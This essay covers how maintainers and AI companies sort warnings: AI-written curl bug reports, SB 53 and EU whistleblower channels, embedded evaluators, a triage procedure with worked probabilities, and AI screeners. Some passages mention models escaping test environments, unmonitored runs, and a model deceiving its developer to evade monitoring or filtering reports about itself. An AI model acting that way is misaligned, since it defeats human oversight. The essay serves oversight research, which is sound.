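Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can often write a few lines of code that exploit it. The program's maintainers can run that code themselves. If it works, it is strong evidence regardless of who sent it, as the Gender Shades audit was.

Some real flaws appear only under rare timing or on particular hardware, so a sender may be right about a flaw but unable to demonstrate it. Some demonstrations are misleading, for instance when a mistake in the sender's test code causes the crash. Maintainers also have to spend time running demonstrations, so they need a way to decide which reports to try first.

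One aid is a severity score. The most widely used system, CVSS, rates each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could reach it, what access the attacker would already need, and how much the attacker could then read, change or shut down. Of the quantities in the earlier arithmetic, the score is closest to the size of the loss. It is calculated on the assumption that the flaw exists, so a sender can give a score of 9.8 to a flaw that does not.

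The sender's reputation can also help with sorting. HackerOne, a company that handles reports for many organisations, adds seven points to a sender's score for a valid report, and takes off five for one that doesn't apply and ten for spam. A sender whose invalid reports all lose five points needs to be right about 42% of the time to break even. The engineer in the worked example, whose warnings are right 17% of the time and well worth checking, would lose about three points per report on average. Staff can avoid this by closing an honest mistake as "informative", which doesn't change the sender's score, so how the system treats cautious reporters depends on how staff use that label.

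These aids came under strain when people began sending reports written by AI. A small team maintains curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs in billions of devices, and began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, said in mid-2025 that about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop", plausible text that nobody had checked. Some described functions that curl does not contain. In 2025, fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw, down from more than one in seven in earlier years. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards to remove the incentive to send worthless reports.

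If each report takes three hours to check, a fall in the share of real reports from 15% to 5% raises the time needed to find one real flaw from 20 hours to 60. Detail also used to be some evidence that a sender was serious, because writing a long technical report took knowledge and effort. Once anyone could produce such a report in a minute, maintainers could learn almost nothing from the detail.

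AI also produced good reports. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of suspected flaws he had found with AI tools, which led to dozens of corrections. In spring 2026 Stenberg said that the flood of slop had become a flood of often very good reports. Willy Tarreau, who works on security for Linux, said that its security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct.

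By late 2026, readers can tell little about whether a report is true from knowing that AI wrote it. Maintainers used to spend their time rejecting false reports, but now they need that time to repair real flaws, and accurate severity scores help them decide which to repair first.

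## Sorting warnings about AI in laboratories and regulators

A software maintainer can often run a demonstration to see whether a reported flaw is real. People who receive warnings about AI systems usually have less evidence to judge them by, and until recently it was often unclear who should receive them. California and the European Union have since set up channels for such warnings, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

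### Where a warning can go in late 2026

| Where the report goes | Who reads it | What the sender hears | Who can overrule the managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's internal channel under California law | Company staff, then the directors each quarter | A monthly update | The directors |
| California's Attorney General | The Attorney General's staff | Nothing guaranteed | A court, if the company broke the law |
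| The EU's AI Office | The office's staff | Updates through a secure inbox | The AI Office, if the company broke the AI Act |

The California rules come from SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text that the California Legislature passed also requires those with revenue above $500 million a year to give certain staff an anonymous way to report a danger and to update them monthly on the investigation. Officers and directors, except any accused in a report, must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. Staff may also go straight to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The act sets no deadline for reaching a decision.

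SB 53 protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this group could include anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. Contractors don't count, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. In January 2026 the institute knew of only one company, OpenAI, that met the definition of a large developer. Others have probably met it since.

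The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or a model's escape from control. The institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths falls short, whereas New York protects people who report a significant danger to one person. An advocate who had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections told the San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers had narrowed them to certain people and certain threats (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

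This matters for warnings like the one from the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about unmonitored tests. SB 53 protects a report to one's own boss only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is on that scale, which is hard to show before anything has gone wrong. Staff who use the anonymous channel need only act in good faith. The institute notes that someone can therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the act if the company retaliates.

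The EU's channel is open to more people. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use it, as Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to the AI Office, which enforces the act for the most general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes an inbox through which staff can ask follow-up questions while the sender stays anonymous. The tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Under the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, companies' own channels in the EU must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

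Members of the public have to use a different form, which requires their identity and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. Users are the most likely to notice a harm that no employee has seen, so the EU offers less protection to some of the people whose warnings it most needs.

Six U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law, and would set no minimum number of deaths. Workers who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay. The bill had not moved beyond committee by June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month, two of its sponsors proposed almost the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence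 bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the amendment the bill's best chance of a vote.

Congress could also weaken the existing protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict, so its protections could disappear unless the federal bill replaced them.

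Companies had some reporting channels before any law required them. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in 2024 and runs an anonymous hotline. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the officer in charge of the policy, and a route to the board for reports about that officer.

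The White House has obtained promises of closer monitoring from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). They signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 and agreed in December on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments gives staff a way to reach the auditor.

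### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of the research group METR would have much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. It likened them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

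METR's role has grown quickly. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had denied that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it worked from internal documents, written answers and staff interviews that Anthropic had arranged. An evaluator who works inside the company can also come across things the company did not think to show.

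The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because an examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR has access because the companies agreed to it, and its main power is to publish. A delay in publishing could defeat the purpose of a report on a model due for release next week, though it does little harm if the report is about last year's incident.

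The new whistleblower law, SB 53, also does not cover the evaluators. It protects staff who take a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. METR is none of these, so on the act's wording an employee who tells METR about a danger has no protection. The institute adds that evaluators have no protection from retaliation either. The gap matters in practice if Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal is right. The published rules that he and his colleagues asked OpenAI for would narrow it.

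### A procedure for sorting reports

None of these rules covers how the person who opens a report should decide whether to investigate it. The failures at NASA, the Post Office and the road safety regulator suggest seven steps for making that decision. No published trial appears to have tested any of them on warnings about AI, so the evidence for them comes from other settings.

| Step | State of the evidence |
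|---|---|
| Record the claim before the name | Partly tested: an experiment shows the bias but not the cure |
| Pool related reports | Argued for, from probability theory and past failures |
| Set the threshold by the size of the possible loss | In established use in medicine and weather forecasting |
| Assign the burden of proof in advance | Argued for, mainly from the Challenger launch |
| Send the case to someone outside the project | In use at the US nuclear regulator, but nobody has published its accuracy |
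| Reply with reasons | In use at the same regulator, with the same gap |
| Re-examine a random sample of closed cases | Argued for, using standard statistics |

A laboratory or regulator can record a warning's claim before its sender's name. A clerk who will not judge the report writes down what it alleges, what evidence supports it and what finding would settle it, and files the name separately. A reviewer first estimates how likely the hazard is, then learns the sender's job and experience, and can change the estimate by giving a reason in writing. Because the record already states what would settle the matter, it will show if the reviewer shifts the criteria, as prejudiced participants did in the college admissions experiment. The reviewer can still take expertise into account, which full anonymity would prevent.

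Before making that estimate, the reviewer searches open and closed files for reports about the same system or the same kind of failure. Ten weak reports can justify a check that none of them would justify alone, as sub-postmasters' complaints about Horizon show. The search should include reports from bug bounty hunters and outside evaluators, and the reviewer should note whether the senders knew of one another's reports. Some patterns will be visible only across companies. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may recognise a problem at one that it has already seen at the other, even if confidentiality stops it from explaining how. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harms after a model's release, which would give a regulator similar reports to pool.

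A warning is again worth investigating if the probability that it is right exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss it could prevent. For a $20,000 check, that threshold is 2% if the hazard would cause $1 million of damage, and 0.002%, or one chance in 50,000, if it would cause $1 billion. Almost any report of a model escaping control would pass the lower threshold, so a company with limited staff also needs to rank reports, which it can do by dividing the expected loss by the cost of the check. The figures below are invented and assume that the check would prevent the whole loss.

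| Report | Probability | Possible loss | Cost of check | Loss averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data has leaked into test logs | 20% | $1 million | $20,000 | $10 |
| A model could break out of its test environment | 0.1% | $1 billion | $200,000 | $5 |
| Some test runs have no monitoring | 2% | $10 million | $5,000 | $40 |

All three checks are worthwhile, but the company should start with the monitoring report, even though it is neither the most likely to be true nor the most alarming. Checking it may also make the escape report easier to settle, because the same logs are relevant to both. The loss column is the weakest part, because nobody has a long record of AI systems escaping control like the records doctors and forecasters use to estimate losses.

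The burden of proof is easiest to assign before anyone raises an objection. A project team can write down the conditions under which it has tested a model, such as which tools it could use, whether it had internet access and how long it ran. The team would then have to prove safety only for runs outside those conditions, which applies Allan McDonald's rule for the booster's tested temperature range to software. A team could describe the tested conditions too broadly, so someone else should sign the description.

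SB 53 already assigns the burden of proof in retaliation lawsuits. The employee must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the employee wins, so a company has good reason to record why it dismisses people.

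The person who decides whether to investigate should not lose anything if the hazard turns out to be real, unlike the manager in the earlier example, who benefited from not looking. This person also needs the power to pause the work and must decide quickly. Under SB 53, a report that arrives just after a quarterly review could take nearly three months to reach the directors, and the tests it concerns may be over by then. It would be better for one senior person outside the project to decide within days and for the directors to review those decisions later.

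A company can satisfy SB 53's monthly update requirement by saying that the investigation is continuing. Giving reasons is more useful, because the person who sent the report can correct them. If the company replies that the test environment blocks internet access, the engineer who sent the report can answer that someone opened a connection last week. That takes one more message and could reverse the company's decision.

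Finally, someone who had no part in the original decisions reopens a random sample of closed cases. This is the only step that measures how many true warnings the earlier steps missed. It does little to hide who reported, because every case in the sample began with a report. A company that wants the protection described by Chassang and Padró i Miquel also has to inspect some projects that no one has reported.

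### Two hundred reports, ten of them serious

Suppose a company receives 200 reports in a quarter and 10 of them are serious. Its screening sends 90% of the serious reports and 20% of the others to investigation. That is 9 serious reports and 38 others, or 47 in all. It closes the remaining 153, including one serious report. A report sent to investigation has a 19% chance of being serious, up from 5% before screening, while a closed report has a 0.65% chance.

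As in the earlier example, suppose a check costs 1 unit and confirming a serious report averts a loss of 50. Investigating all 200 reports would avert losses of 500 and cost 200, a net gain of 300. Investigating only the 47 selected by screening would avert losses of 450 and cost 47, a net gain of 403. Screening is therefore worth about 100 units, minus the cost of the screeners.

That result depends on the size of the loss. The company would have to make 153 more checks to find the one serious report it missed, so closing the cases is right only if the loss from missing it is smaller than the cost of those checks. If investigating a serious report averts a loss of 500 instead of 50, investigating every report is worth 4,800 and investigating only the 47 is worth 4,453. The company should then use its screening only to decide which reports to investigate first, and should eventually investigate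 them all.

If the missed report concerns the same fault as one of the nine that passed, and the reports are pooled, the investigator who opens that case will see both without extra investigation.

A random recheck of 30 closed cases has a 20% chance of including the missed report. The recheck takes 30 reviews and averts harm equivalent to about 10 reviews on average, so prevention alone does not justify it. It is worth doing because it tests the screening. If the screeners catch only half of the serious reports, leaving 5 among 157 closed cases, a recheck of 30 has a 66% chance of finding at least one of them.

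One clean sample is weak evidence that the screening is good, because good screening produces one 80% of the time and poor screening 34% of the time. Four clean samples in a row are about 31 times as likely if the screening is good than if it is poor. A company with similar numbers of reports each quarter would therefore need about a year to be fairly sure, and may have released several new models by then. It can learn sooner by rechecking more cases, especially reports where a miss would do the most harm.

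### Objections to the procedure

Companies worry, with some reason, that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a written claim seldom needs to include a model's secrets, and an evaluator can read the rest on the company's premises.

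Secrecy can also protect the company while harming everyone else. The law professor Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes courts that denied defendants access to the code behind the evidence used to convict them. Tracy Felstead was similarly denied Horizon's records. Katyal argues that protecting whistleblowers can offset some of this secrecy. Since 2016, American law has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. Many dangers from AI involve no such violation, so this immunity may not cover the employees who know most about them.

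People will also try to game the procedure. An employee who expects to be dismissed may file a report to gain protection, and several colleagues may send the same complaint to make it look independently confirmed. Reviewers can limit this by asking each sender what they saw for themselves. The company can class awkward reports as less than catastrophic or choose a lenient auditor, as the White House accord would let it do. Outsiders should therefore draw the random sample and see every report the company closed, however it classed them.

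Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The example calls for 47 investigations and 30 rechecks a quarter. At $20,000 each, these would cost about $6.2 million a year, which is about 1.2% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for OpenAI. A start-up with ten employees could not afford this and has nobody outside the project to review a case, so it would need to share a reviewer with other companies or rely on a regulator.

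Regulators may be unable to evaluate warnings about AI or act on them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that the Attorney General's staff must be able to understand and test a claim that a model has evaded its developer's control. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert. The institute adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken a law. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat, because a court can award damages and legal fees.

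Some dangers are outside the regulator's authority. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* compares this with the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people. The federal government's arrangement with the companies is voluntary. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, reported doubts about enforcement before the White House had released the text.

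A weak regulator can still pool reports that individual companies would keep separate. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed, with names removed. If the summary gives the number and subjects of the reports, staff at one company may learn that people elsewhere have seen the same problem, as sub-postmasters did from Computer Weekly in 2009.

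Reviewers can be biased even if they never see a name. A report may concern people whom the reviewer takes less seriously, as with the doctor whose colleagues dismissed what he told them about fibromyalgia. Its style may show that the sender is a contractor or is writing in a second language, and in a small team the subject alone may identify the sender. The rechecks could reveal such a bias if missed reports clustered around particular subjects or groups of users, but with one miss a quarter, a company would need years to see a pattern. It could find out sooner by sending reviewers versions of an invented report that differ only in which group of users is harmed.

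### Whether AI models could do the screening

AI models could read 200 reports in minutes, and they don't themselves fear missing a deadline or being blamed for a recall. The closest test of whether they would judge well is *TASTE* (August 2026), in which Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the expert labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that humans would agree with those labels 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

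Even the 60% is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score at least that high about one time in 25, and 60% was the best score among several models.

Signal detection theory lets us compare these scores with the screening in the example. If the evidence for true and false reports follows bell curves of the same width, a screener's score on pairs determines how many false reports it must let through to catch a given share of the true ones. The table shows this number for the same 200 reports, with each screener set to catch 9 of the 10 serious ones.

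| Screener | Picks the right one of a pair | Other reports passed | Total sent to investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screening in the example | 93% | 20% | 47 |
| Humans on *TASTE* | 77% | 59% | 122 |
| Best model on *TASTE* in August | 60% | 82% | 165 |
| Guessing | 50% | 90% | 180 |

A model that sorted reports only as well as the best model judged proposals would save the company just 15 investigations compared with guessing. Judging by the table, the screening in the example may also be unrealistically good, since the human figure is well below it.

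Sorting reports is probably easier than judging research proposals, however. Whether a proposal is promising is partly a matter of taste, and finding out may take years. If someone reports that nobody monitored a test, a company can check the logs the same day. Models may therefore do much better on reports than on *TASTE*. A company can test this by giving them old reports whose outcomes it knows, provided the models did not see those outcomes in training.

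Until someone has done that, models are better suited to work that a person can check. They can search thousands of old files for reports that resemble a new one, and the reviewer can read the matches. They can try to reproduce a fault, as researchers already do with AI tools in software security. A model can also act as a second reader that reopens cases but never closes them. If the August model picked which 30 of the 153 closed cases to recheck, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first screeners, it would find the missed report about 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a random draw. The company would still need a random sample, because it can't tell from the model's picks how many serious reports remain among the cases the model passed over.

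No model should screen reports about itself. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If that model also screened reports, anyone reporting it would be relying on it to pass the report on. Using a different version from the same company only partly solves this, because models with similar training may share the same fault. An outside evaluator could screen reports with another company's model, or have a person read every report of this kind of deception.
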